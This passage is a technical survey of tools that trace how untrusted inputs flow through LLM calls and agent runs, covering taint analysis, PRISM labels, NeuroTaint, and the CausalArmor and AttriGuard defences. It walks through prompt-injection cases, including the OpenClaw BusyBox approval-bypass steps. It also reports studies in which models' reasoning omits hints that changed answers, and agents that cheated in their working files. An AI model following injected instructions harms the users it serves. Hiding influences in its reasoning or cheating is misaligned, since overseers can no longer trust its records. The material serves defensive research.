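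A tool can also treat the model's output as a source. A rule in AWS's *April 2026 change log* (2026) flags Python programs that pass a model's output, without cleaning it, to functions that run code or query a database. He, Wang and colleagues, in *TaintP2X*, built a fuller version on Pysa, an open-source taint analysis tool for Python. It works in four steps:

1. It finds calls to 97 known functions that return model output, 49 from model providers and 48 from libraries that wrap them.
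2. A language model reads the surrounding code and identifies further wrapper functions that the developers wrote themselves.
3. Pysa follows the returned values towards 236 sinks, such as functions that run commands or open files.
4. A language model discards paths where the prompt is fixed text, and paths where the program adequately checks the output before using it.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities. On 4,772 code repositories, it reported 95 real paths and 168 false ones before its fourth and last step, and 78 real and 36 false ones after it. That step raised the share of correct reports from 36% to 68% but also removed 17 real paths.

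TaintP2X checks whether a user can control anything in the prompt, but not which part of the prompt the model used. In the invoice example, it would report that the model's output reaches the payment function regardless of whether the account number came from the email or from the firm's own records. *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps* (Sen and Liu, 2026) proposes a static analysis for applications that several people share, and it too lists the model's opacity as an open problem.

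### Five levels of preserved information

Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) first published their study as *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, in which one model assigned labels from a set of 24. The current version, *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, introduces the name PRISM, uses 25 labels and assigns them by consensus of three models. The labels describe what happened to an input inside the model call, unlike the trust and secrecy labels of information-flow control.

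The labels are ordered by how much of the input remains in the output. The examples in the table come from the study.

| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The wording | "GDP of France" appears in a sentence giving the figure |
| 3 | The meaning, in other words | "fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| 2 | The main points | A 500-word document becomes a two-sentence summary |
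| 1 | One property | A product review becomes the rating 4 |
| 0 | Nothing visible | "You are a helpful assistant" leaves no trace |

The labels are more specific than the levels. At level 3, a translation and a paraphrase have different labels, as do a yes-or-no decision and a ranking at level 1. Other labels record the form of the output, because a request is usually harmless when reworded in ordinary prose but may not be when turned into a database command. One input can have several labels. If a user asks for a script that renames photos, the output may repeat the word "photos" and contain new code written to the user's specification.

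Four labels in the first version make up the blocked set. They cover inputs that the model ignored, inputs it lacked the context to use, inputs it lacked the tools to use, and inputs it refused to act on. PRISM treats an input as unreachable only if all its labels are in the blocked set. If *L*(*p*) is the set of labels on input *p* and *N* is the blocked set, the rule is

*p* is unreachable if and only if *L*(*p*) ⊆ *N*.

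A single label outside the set is enough to keep the input. The input counts as reaching the output even if the label is "mostly common knowledge", which describes an answer the model could largely have given without the input. This is cautious, since the label belongs to level 0 and describes weak influence.

PRISM's "reach" is close to visible use, but it applies to whole placeholders. If the program pastes the printer's email into one placeholder, the entire email is reachable because the account number appears in the payment. That includes the closing line, "Have a good weekend", which PRISM could exclude only if the program put it in a separate placeholder.

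### How many inputs leave no trace

Xu and colleagues started from Python files on GitHub that contain model calls, but did not run the applications. For the first version, GPT-5.2 read each file, found the calls and invented a realistic value for each placeholder. GPT-5.2 then answered the finished prompts, which gave the researchers an output to compare with each input. For example, if a program asks its user for a question, the study contains one question the user might have asked and one answer to it.

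The current version covers 8,119 pairs of a placeholder and an output. In about 570 of them (7.0%), every label is in the blocked set. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the three models scored 0.77 with each other and 0.72 with people. This is good agreement for a scheme with 25 overlapping labels, but judgments about individual inputs can still differ.

The first version put the blocked share at 15.4% of 9,083 pairs, more than twice the share in the second version. The two versions differ in their samples and labelling, so the gap cannot be attributed to either alone. Xu and colleagues later reused the labels in *Sightline*, where the share was 12–14%. All three shares are small, but a tool that uses these labels to discard inputs depends on the cases where the estimates differ.

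Many of the ignored inputs are also of little interest to a security analyst. The study's examples include standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant" and settings such as the name of the current folder. A developer usually writes the instructions, so a taint tool that marks only data from users would not mark them. Removing a mark is more useful when the mark came from an outsider's text.

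### From the output to a dangerous operation

To test the labels on a security task, Xu and colleagues drew 500 files at random and kept the 62 that contain a sink. They paired each placeholder with each sink in its file, which gave 353 pairs. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who fully controlled the placeholder could get content to reach the sink through the model's response. By majority vote, the answer was yes for 110 pairs and no for 243.

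Reporting every pair finds all 110 real cases (100% recall), but only 31.2% of the reports are correct (31.2% precision). F1 combines recall and precision into one score, which is high only if both are high. The table gives the results from the first version, in which Claude Opus 4.6 read the code.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every pair | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% | 243 | 0 |
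| Drop blocked inputs, report the rest | 34.6% | 98.2% | 51.2% | 204 | 2 |
| Model reads code, prompt and output | 75.9% | 80.0% | 77.9% | 28 | 22 |
| Same, with the labels added | 89.7% | 70.9% | 79.2% | 9 | 32 |
| Drop blocked inputs, then model reads code | 98.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 2 | 14 |

The current version of PRISM reaches an F1 of up to 81.7%. The best row in its results table, for GPT-5.5, implies about 39 false alarms and 7 misses. The paper's error analysis instead gives 17 of each, which would make F1 84.5%, so it cannot describe the same result. According to the table, the current version misses half as many real cases as the first version but raises many more false alarms. A security team may prefer that trade despite the lower F1.

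The second row of the table shows the effect of the labels alone. Dropping every fully blocked input reduced the false alarms from 243 to 204. In the current version, only 26 of the 243 pairs that did not propagate have the label "ignored". Most of the false alarms therefore involve inputs that the model used, in programs where its output never reaches the sink. For example, a program might show the model's answer in a chat window and elsewhere run a fixed command to clear its temporary files. Reporting every pair would wrongly link the user's question to that command, and knowing how the model used the question would not correct the mistake.

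This also makes 31.2% a poor measure of conservative merge. A taint tool with conservative merge would still follow the marked output through the code, which reporting every pair does not do. If a tool followed the output perfectly and its only false alarms were the 26 pairs with ignored inputs, its precision would be 110 out of 136, or about 81%, without judging what the model had used.

The design of the best method in the table supports the same reading. After the labels have removed the blocked inputs, the second model receives the source code and the sink's location, and answers whether an attacker could exploit the model call's output there. The question doesn't name the placeholder, so two inputs to the same call that both pass the first step lead to the same question, and only random variation in the answers can distinguish them. The method still scored 92.3%, so for most pairs the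 right answer depended on the code after the call.

Xu and colleagues did not report how the second model performs without the labels, so their results give only an upper limit on how much the first step adds. The labels removed 41 pairs, 39 of them correctly. If the second model had wrongly reported all 39 and also missed the other two, F1 would have been 77.7%. The labels therefore account for at most about 15 percentage points of the 92.3%, and less if the model would have rejected some of the 39 anyway.

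The ablation of TaintP2X, which added the tool's components one at a time, produced a similar result on different programs. Having a model review each path, including any checks on the output, cut false reports from 168 to 47. Adding the test for fixed prompts cut them only to 36 and also removed seven real paths. He and colleagues tested whether a user could control the prompt, not whether the model used the input, but most of the reduction in their sample also came from having a model examine the whole path.

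### An approval check in OpenClaw

Xu and colleagues also tested their labels on OpenClaw, the assistant in which an attacker's message could cause a password leak. They reviewed all its closed reports of prompt injection and kept the six they could still reproduce with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each vulnerability gave two pairs, one from the code before the repair, which they counted as vulnerable, and one from the code after it, which they counted as safe.

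In the first version of the study, the labels alone classified all 12 pairs correctly. Reporting every pair raised six false alarms, while a model that read the code, prompt and output missed two vulnerable pairs and raised one false alarm. According to Xu and colleagues, the model used the injected text in all six cases before the repair, but afterwards ignored it in five and refused in the sixth. They attribute this change to the repairs, which clean or isolate the attacker's text so that the model no longer acts on it.

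That explanation cannot be right for one of the six, CVE-2026-22175. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws.) OpenClaw can ask its user before running a command, and the user can choose to allow a program always. GitHub's *GHSA-GWQP-86Q6-W47G* (2026), the advisory for this flaw, describes how it handled BusyBox and Toybox, which each bundle many small programs into one. One of the bundled programs is a shell, which can run any command passed to it. Before the repair, an attack could go as follows:

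1. The model requests `busybox sh -c 'echo warmup-ok'`, which only prints a short text, and the user chooses to allow it always.
2. OpenClaw fails to recognise BusyBox as a wrapper around another command. It stores permission for `busybox` instead of `echo`.
3. The model later requests `busybox sh -c 'id > marker'`, which writes details of the user's account to a file. The request matches the stored permission, so OpenClaw runs it without asking.

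The attacker's text can enter at the third step. An advisory in the OSV database on a closely related flaw in the same approval system mentions prompt injection as one way for an attacker to influence the command.

OpenClaw's *fix* makes the program check the command inside the wrapper. It now stores permission for `echo`, so the command in the third step needs a new approval. If OpenClaw cannot safely identify the inner command, it stores no permission. The fix changes the approval code, its tests and the documentation, but no prompt. NIST's *CVE-2026-22175 Detail* classifies the weakness as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, which is an old kind of mistake in ordinary code.

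Given the same conversation, the repair therefore does not change how likely the model is to request the harmful command, so a label based on comparing the input with the model's output should not change either. If the recorded label did change from used to blocked, the cause must have been chance or some difference in how the researchers reconstructed the two cases. PRISM's verdict on the repaired code matched the expected answer, but PRISM judged from the prompt and the output, and the repair takes effect only after the model has produced its output.

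The expected answer overstated the safety of the repaired version. CraftedSignal's *OpenClaw Weakened Exec Approval Binding Vulnerability* (2026) reports that versions from 2026.2.23, the release with the repair, until 2026.4.12 let attackers bypass approval by disguising which BusyBox or Toybox program would run. An auditor who had cleared the repaired version because the model refused one injected request would have missed this second flaw.

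The six cases are weak evidence of accuracy in general. Xu and colleagues selected vulnerabilities that still worked on current models, so the model was certain to use the injected text before the code was repaired. The perfect score therefore depends on the six repaired cases, and the labels cannot explain the outcome in at least one of them.

### Shorter program slices

The labels are also useful outside security, in program slicing. A backward slice collects all the code that can affect a chosen point in a program, which helps developers understand or debug that point. If the point is a model call, an ordinary slicer includes the code behind every placeholder. Xu and colleagues used the labels to make CodeQL leave out code that feeds only blocked inputs.

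Over 295 files, the slices shrank by 1.1% on average. The tool removed lines from only 14 files, where the average reduction was 23%. The first version, which blocked more inputs, shrank the slices by 1.3% on average over the same number of files, and by 15% on average in the 26 files with any reduction.

Most files have nothing to remove because the model visibly used every input. Even when the model ignored an input, often little can be removed, because the input comes from a single line that defines a constant or is joined with other inputs on a line that the slice has to keep. The best case in the first version was BabyCommandAGI, an agent whose slice fell from 127 lines to 79, accounting for 48 of the 163 lines removed in the whole experiment. The removed code included the logic for tracking the current folder and formatting a history of earlier commands.

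Xu and colleagues checked all 163 lines and found that none contributed content to the recorded outputs. This is enough to explain those outputs, but not to predict what a change to the code might do, which Xu and colleagues suggest as another use. The model may not use the current folder to print a greeting but need it to delete a file. A tool that had removed the folder-tracking code would then fail to warn the developer about a change that matters.

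### A refusal depends on the input

The blocked set contains some inputs that plainly changed the output. Suppose the printer's email ends by asking how to pick a lock, and the model replies that it can't help with that. The reply contains none of the email's content, so the email could get the refusal label and count as unreachable. But this was actual use, because without that request the model would have given the program a payment instruction instead of refusing.

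Given PRISM's own labels, its treatment of refusals is hard to defend as a general account of use. If a program prompts a model to judge whether a message is acceptable and the model answers "no", PRISM gives the message the label for a yes-or-no decision and counts it as reachable. If the model refuses to process the same message, PRISM counts it as unreachable. Yet both outputs carry about one bit of information about the message, and a reader can tell from either one that the message's content decided the outcome.

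The labels for missing context and missing tools have the same difficulty. A model that receives a web address but can't open web pages may reply that it needs the text of the page. If the program had supplied the text, the model might have summarised it. The address affected the reply even though the model could not use it as intended.

For some security questions, the exclusion is still reasonable. An attacker who wants a program to run a particular command gains nothing from "I can't help with that", since the reply contains no command. The exclusion is less safe when the concern is secrecy or reliability. If a secret email triggers a refusal, someone who sees the refusal learns something about the email. An attacker could also add a forbidden request to an invoice so that the model refuses to process it and the firm doesn't get paid. A label tracker that dropped the email's or invoice's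 label from the refusal would hide the cause of the problem.

Refusals were rare in the study, so changing the rule would barely alter the overall figures. In the first version, only 22 of 9,083 pairs had the refusal label, while 1,202 had the label "ignored". But the study used ordinary values that a model had invented, and attackers trying to provoke refusals would cause many more.

### One invented value and every value an attacker could choose

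The labels record visible use, because each describes one output for one invented value. The reviewers in the security test instead considered an attacker who could choose any value, so their answers describe possible influence.

Some inputs in the results could influence the model without being visibly used, like the closing line of the printer's email. In the current version, 30 of the 353 pairs are labelled "ignored", and the reviewers decided that an attacker's content could reach the sink in four of them. The model had ignored a harmless value, but it might well follow a hostile one in the same place. Thirty pairs are too few for a precise rate, but an error rate of roughly one in eight is high for a filter meant to declare inputs safe. In the first version, requiring every label to be in the blocked set made the filter more reliable, and two of the 41 inputs it removed could reach the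 sink.

Xu and colleagues attribute those two to labelling errors. They give the example of a system prompt that subtly affects the style of the code the model writes. But a person comparing that prompt with the code might correctly report no visible trace of it. The label would then miss the model's actual use of the prompt, and more careful labelling would not fix that.

The propagation rates for the individual labels show that visible use of an input is only loosely connected to danger. In the first version, the reviewers judged that an attacker could reach the sink through 14.3% of inputs labelled "ignored", 2.3% of inputs that the model had summarised, and 95.2% of inputs from which it had written program code. Although a summary uses its input, these programs almost never passed one to an operation that could do harm. They sometimes passed the output of a call with an ignored input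 to such an operation.

A tool could reduce the mismatch by running each prompt with several values, including injected instructions, and blocking an input only if it left no trace in any of the outputs. That would require more model calls and could still miss the one wording of an injected instruction that works. An auditor who wants to explain a single past action has less need for other values, because the actual input and output are on record. The auditor could apply PRISM's labels to that record without inventing any values. However, an agent's record usually contains many model calls, and an input may influence the final action only through what the agent wrote or stored several steps earlier.

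## NeuroTaint: tracing influence through recorded agent runs

NeuroTaint, an auditing tool from April 2026, looks for influence across a whole agent run instead of a single model call. The operator lists which tools count as sources and which as sinks. NeuroTaint records the agent's tool calls as they happen and reports afterwards which untrusted inputs affected which consequential actions, but it doesn't block anything.

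Its designers give three examples of influence that is hard to find by searching one session for copied text:

- An agent paraphrases a patient's note on the way to a sink, so the meaning arrives but the wording doesn't.
- A poisoned search result changes which tool the agent calls.
- An agent stores a confidential financial forecast in memory and uses it three days later, in a new session, to write a report.

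### Carrying marks from one session to the next

NeuroTaint builds a graph of the run. Each node records a tool call, its arguments, the marks on its data and its session. Each edge links an earlier call to a later one and records which check found the link and with what confidence. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the marks with it. At the end of the session, NeuroTaint writes the whole graph to disk.

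In the forecast example, the agent's call to the memory tool creates a marked node. Three days later, NeuroTaint loads the graph and restores the note's mark when the agent retrieves it. When the agent writes the report, the graph contains a path from the forecast to the report. NeuroTaint doesn't report a flow yet, because the agent may have ignored the forecast. SPA also stores labels with data, but it uses them to reject plans. NeuroTaint uses its graph to list the sources that could have affected an action, and then tests them.

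### Comparing words and meanings

The tests begin with the text. NeuroTaint compares each source with the arguments of the sink, starting with the cheapest check and stopping when one succeeds:

1. It adds a random code to the text that a source tool returns. If the code appears in the sink's arguments, the agent has copied it there.
2. It finds the longest sequence that the two texts share and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. A result of at least 0.15 counts as a match.
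3. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. NeuroTaint computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way, and counts 0.60 or more as a match.
4. It splits a long source into passages of a few sentences and compares each passage separately, because one malicious paragraph barely changes the overall meaning of a long web page.

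Comparing meanings can catch a paraphrase, such as the paraphrase of the patient's note. In another example from the NeuroTaint paper, a web page contains an instruction to forward all mail to an attacker's address, and the agent rewrites it as advice to cc an archiving service.

The random code works only if NeuroTaint is running during the session, because the agent has to read the code along with the text. An auditor who has only an ordinary log has to rely on the other three checks.

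All four checks look for visible use. They attribute it to a tool's whole result, much as PRISM attributes it to a whole placeholder.

### Asking what would have happened

A source may affect an agent's decision even if no text matches. Suppose an email posing as a policy update tells an agent to forward all mail to a "compliance" address that the attacker controls. The agent later forwards an ordinary customer message there. The NeuroTaint paper uses this example because the forwarded message shares no text with the policy email. The example is imperfect because the address in the forwarding call presumably came from that email, so some text does match.

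NeuroTaint replaces the email in the recorded history with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call with the same arguments. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports that the email influenced the call.

To test for this kind of influence, NeuroTaint's published prompt gives a judge model two versions of the history and asks it to predict what the agent would do in the altered one. The agent is not run again, although the paper defines this influence by what a second run would do and describes the step as querying the agent again. The judge also gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, which the paper says is not a calibrated probability.

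The verdict is therefore only as accurate as the judge's prediction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested such predictions against real re-runs. They looked for unexpected model behaviour in ordinary conversations, edited the prompts, and sampled 30 responses to each version. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency shifted by at most 15.

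In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the mistake to 1 of 30 responses. Someone reading the original conversation would have had little reason to suspect the names. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the predicting model three tools for examining the other model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone.

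NeuroTaint's judge usually has an easier task, because removing a whole email is a bigger change than renaming two parameters. But NeuroTaint's designers compared the judge's verdicts with the intended answers to their test scenarios, not with real re-runs.

Even a perfect judge would miss some influence, because NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time. If two poisoned web pages give the agent the same instruction, replacing either one doesn't change what the agent does, so NeuroTaint would report neither page. The two due dates in the invoice example have the same problem. If the agent acts only because it has read both sources, NeuroTaint does report both.

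### Results on TaintBench

NeuroTaint's designers tested it on their own benchmark, TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent-building toolkits. Half the scenarios contain a flow from a source to a sink. The designers ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and took the majority verdict. For comparison, they also ran a tracker modelled on FIDES.

NeuroTaint had an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for the FIDES-style baseline. Auditing a recorded execution took 0.25 seconds on average and didn't delay the agent, because it ran afterwards. Each query to the judge used 457 tokens on average. The table shows where both tools went wrong. Errors are misses in the first eight rows and false alarms in the last four.

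| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint errors | Baseline errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies a test marker exactly | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Agent copies other text | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| Meaning survives several rewordings | 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Match appears only in separate passages | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Source affects the decision, no text at the sink | 40 | 3 | 23 |
| Flow passes through memory or another agent | 30 | 2 | 25 |
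| Source is trusted or has no label | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Borderline similarity of meaning | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Source and sink both occur, no flow | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Source and sink share a topic, no flow | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Model could know the content anyway | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean run | 40 | 0 | 0 |

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and the sink shared only a topic. An agent that reads several emails about an invoice and then writes about the invoice creates this situation, so it is probably much more common in real work than in TaintBench. If 100 of the 200 scenarios without a flow had been of this kind and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have fallen from 92% to about 65%.

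A stronger model can remove many of these false alarms. The designers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 203 flows NeuroTaint had reported and asked whether a security filter should block each action. It dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also 8 of the 187 real flows. However, the designers had instructed it to treat cases with a merely similar topic as safe and test markers as sensitive data, which gave it a lot of information about how the benchmark worked.

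Some details of the test favour NeuroTaint. The groups of scenarios with a flow closely match NeuroTaint's checks, including one group for exact markers and another for separate passages. The designers fixed the labels before comparing the tools, and two designers reviewed every scenario, but these steps don't make the mix of scenarios representative of real agents.

The thresholds are a more serious concern. NeuroTaint used a similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies", instead of the usual 0.60. If these policies cover the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the stricter threshold applied in exactly the cases where an alarm would have been wrong. Someone auditing a real run would not know when to use it.

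The labels also describe the flows each scenario should contain, even if they don't occur in a particular run. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the labeled flows when the agent was GPT-4.1 mini, but 54.7% when it was Claude Opus 4.6. The designers suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sink. If so, NeuroTaint was marked as missing flows that never occurred.

### Why the FIDES-style baseline misses flows

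The FIDES baseline missed 92 of the 200 flows, including 6 of the 15 in which the agent copied a marker exactly. This is surprising because a conservative tracker should raise many false alarms but miss very little. FIDES gives a model's output every label in the model's context. When a tool writes to stored data, FIDES also gives that data the labels of the call, its arguments and anything the tool read. Those labels would remain after a paraphrase or three days in storage.

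The TaintBench paper says that the baseline looks for a path from source to sink within one session and cannot trace influence through rewording, decisions or later reuse. That may describe the paper's own tracker, but it doesn't describe FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it, and it doesn't explain why the baseline missed copies.

The results for individual toolkits suggest that many of the baseline's errors came from how the designers connected it to each toolkit. In Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern, the baseline reported nothing in any of their 80 scenarios, which accounts for 40 of its misses. It raised no false alarms in AutoGen and LangGraph, but in each of 12 other toolkits it flagged eight of the ten scenarios without a flow. All the toolkits use scenarios from the same templates, so a tracker that simply carries labels forward should behave similarly in each.

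A real label tracker would probably fail in the scenarios with trusted or unlabelled sources, since it cannot carry a label that nobody attached. There are only ten of these scenarios, and the baseline missed nine.

Overall, the baseline flagged 54% of the scenarios with a flow and 53% of those without one, barely better than chance. Flagging all 400 would have given an F1 of 0.667. A working conservative tracker with persistent labels would have an F1 of about 0.69 if it missed only the ten flows from trusted or unlabelled sources and raised an alarm in every scenario without a flow except the 40 clean runs. NeuroTaint missed 13 flows but raised only 16 false alarms, compared with the 160 such a tracker would raise, so its advantage on this benchmark would come entirely from raising fewer false alarms.

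Those false alarms matter more when auditing past actions than when blocking actions in advance, as FIDES does. The two tools performed almost identically on two benchmarks from other researchers, which label unsafe actions instead of flows. The tools' F1 scores differed by at most 0.001 on InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on 79 cases from ToolEmu.

### Hints that change an answer

An agent's log may also contain reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. If this reasoning always mentioned the inputs that affected the action, an auditor could find them by reading it. Researchers have tested this by asking a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, picking out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

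Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so greater length didn't indicate that the reasoning was complete. When training made models rely more on hints to earn a reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

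Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions and 12 models whose weights are public. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method, which first searched for keywords and then passed unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The difference between the two methods was much larger for some kinds of hint.

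| What the hint contains | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

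The gap for the professor's opinion probably exists because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the opinion. A model can mention an input and then give other reasons for its answer, so a mention in the log doesn't prove that the model used the input.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in this test, nearly twice the rate that Anthropic reported. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, later changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. Such rates depend on the model, the kind of hint and the judge, so an auditor can't use one as a general error rate for logs.

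What an auditor can find also depends on which part of the output is logged. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. An auditor who has only the final answers would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements. Some commercial models provide only a summary of their reasoning, which may also omit the mention.

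Models may also be least likely to acknowledge inputs that seem harmless. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but less than 2% of the helpful ones.

Leaving out a hint doesn't necessarily make the rest of a model's reasoning false, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. A hint might lead the model to examine one option more closely and find good reasons for it, which it then reports accurately. But an auditor who reads the reasoning to find out which inputs affected the answer would still miss the hint.

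### Hints in what a tool returns

Most of these experiments put the hint in the user's message, but agents often get information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. The test gives a model a task, such as advising on a county board's vote about resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's political leaning. The same evidence appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call that the researchers wrote in advance. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model must infer them.

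Gema and colleagues checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models they tested, the reasoning included such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool. Such decisions were also less common when the model had to infer the user's preference. The share of all analysed responses that took the user's side without such a decision in the reasoning was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results, depending on the model.

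Coincidence may explain part of this difference. Each question had two sides, so a model could ignore the evidence of the user's views and still agree with the user, in which case it would have no decision to record. Excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without that evidence limited such coincidences but could not rule them out for every remaining answer.

Agents sometimes disclose what they find. Gema and colleagues describe a benchmark by Thaman (2026) in which agents found ways to cheat in their working files. When they cheated, they openly gave a rationale for it in their reasoning 72% of the time. Cheating often takes several deliberate steps, which a model may need to write out, but a model can lean towards a user's opinion without planning.

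Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna read the conversations and estimate how far each answer had been tailored to the user. Also letting it read the reasoning improved its estimates slightly when the evidence was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the evidence came from a tool. With GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, the reasoning improved the estimates slightly in both cases.

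Asking for better records did not reliably help. When the models were told to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap between tools and user messages narrowed in seven and widened in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often adopted preferences from the user's message without recording that they had done so.

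## AttriGuard and CausalArmor: changing an input and checking the action again

NeuroTaint has a model predict what an agent would have done without an input. A more direct way to test whether the agent used the input is to change it, run the agent's model again and see whether the action changes. CausalArmor and AttriGuard, two early-2026 defences against prompt injection, apply versions of this test just before the agent acts.

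### Scoring the recorded action

The test can compare probabilities instead of actions. The program takes the action *Y* that the model chose and computes its probability given the full prompt *C*. It then removes one piece of the prompt, *X*, and computes the probability of the same action again. The leave-one-out score is

Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*).

Suppose an agent proposes to pay the printer's invoice, and the 20-digit account number appears only in the printer's email. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

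| Piece removed | Probability of the same payment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | – |
| "Have a good weekend" | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Calendar note with the due date | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| The user's request | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| The whole email | about 10⁻²⁰ | 46 |

Without the email, the model would have to guess 20 digits, so the email gets by far the highest score. The calendar note gets a low score because the email also gives the due date.

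A positive score doesn't always mean that the action would have been different. A fall in the payment's probability from 0.98 to 0.60 gives a score of 0.49, but the payment is still the most likely action.

This way of scoring comes from research on text. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of a prompt led a model to write a particular statement, which they distinguish from the parts that support it. For example, if a model misreads a sentence in the prompt and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement even though nothing in the prompt supports it.

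ContextCite used leave-one-out as a baseline, which needs a separate model run for every source and is slow when each sentence counts as one. ContextCite's own method removes random subsets of the sources and fits a linear model that predicts the statement's probability from which sources remain. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because usually only a few sources matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer.

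### CausalArmor: the request against each tool result

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the score to detect prompt injection. Normally, the user's request should be the main reason for an action. After a successful injection, the main reason is a tool result, and the request hardly matters because the agent would follow the injected instruction whatever the user had asked for.

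CausalArmor runs its test only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file:

1. A small open model, Gemma-3-12B, computes the leave-one-out scores of the user's request and of each untrusted tool result. It stands in for the agent's own model, because commercial services often don't provide the necessary probabilities.
2. The program divides each score by the number of tokens in the proposed action, so that one threshold can serve for long and short actions.
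3. It flags every tool result whose score is higher than the request's score minus a margin τ. The default margin is zero, and a larger one flags more results.
4. Another model rewrites the flagged results, removing instructions and keeping facts that are relevant to the request.
5. The program blanks out everything the agent wrote after the first flagged result. The agent then proposes a new action, which the program runs without testing it again.

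Blanking the agent's earlier reasoning matters because that reasoning can repeat an injected instruction. In one example, a user asks the agent to follow a landlord's notice about a rent increase. An attacker has added text claiming that the file is only a preview and that the agent must send money to unlock the rest. The program removed this claim from the file, but the agent still sent the money because its earlier reasoning had accepted the claim. Blanking the reasoning reduced the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

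In the invoice example, CausalArmor would flag the printer's email, since 46 is more than 3.9, although the email contains no attack. The score cannot distinguish text that supplies an account number from text that orders a payment. The mistake would cause some delay, but the payment could still go ahead if the rewritten email kept the account number. Kim and colleagues report that the request had more influence than the tool results in AgentDojo runs without attacks, but tasks like this one may be exceptions to that aggregate result.

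They also prove an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds at any point in a run:

*T* · *m* · e^−(β + γ)

Here *T* is the number of steps and *m* is the number of malicious actions available. β is the model's own preference for the right action once the injected text is gone, and γ is the further advantage that the rewritten text gives that action. Both are differences in log-probability. With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.2%. But the proof assumes that the rewriting works, and the researchers did not measure γ for each malicious action, so the formula sets a standard for the rewriting without showing that the rewriting meets it.

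### AttriGuard: the same facts without the orders

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the facts in tool results and tries to remove only the results' power to instruct the agent. The paper labels a tool call "intent-supported" if the user's task justifies it, given what the agent has done so far, and "observation-driven" if producing it requires influence from untrusted tool results beyond what the task warrants.

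AttriGuard defines the control effect of tool results by comparing them with an imagined version that contains the same facts but cannot steer the agent. If a call has probability *p* with the real results and *p*₀ with the imagined ones, the control effect on that call is log *p* − log *p*₀. This is the leave-one-out score, except that the tool results are replaced instead of removed.

Control potency measures how far the tool results shift the agent's choices overall. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions over possible sets of tool calls:

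CP = Σ P(*c*) · log [P(*c*) / P₀(*c*)].

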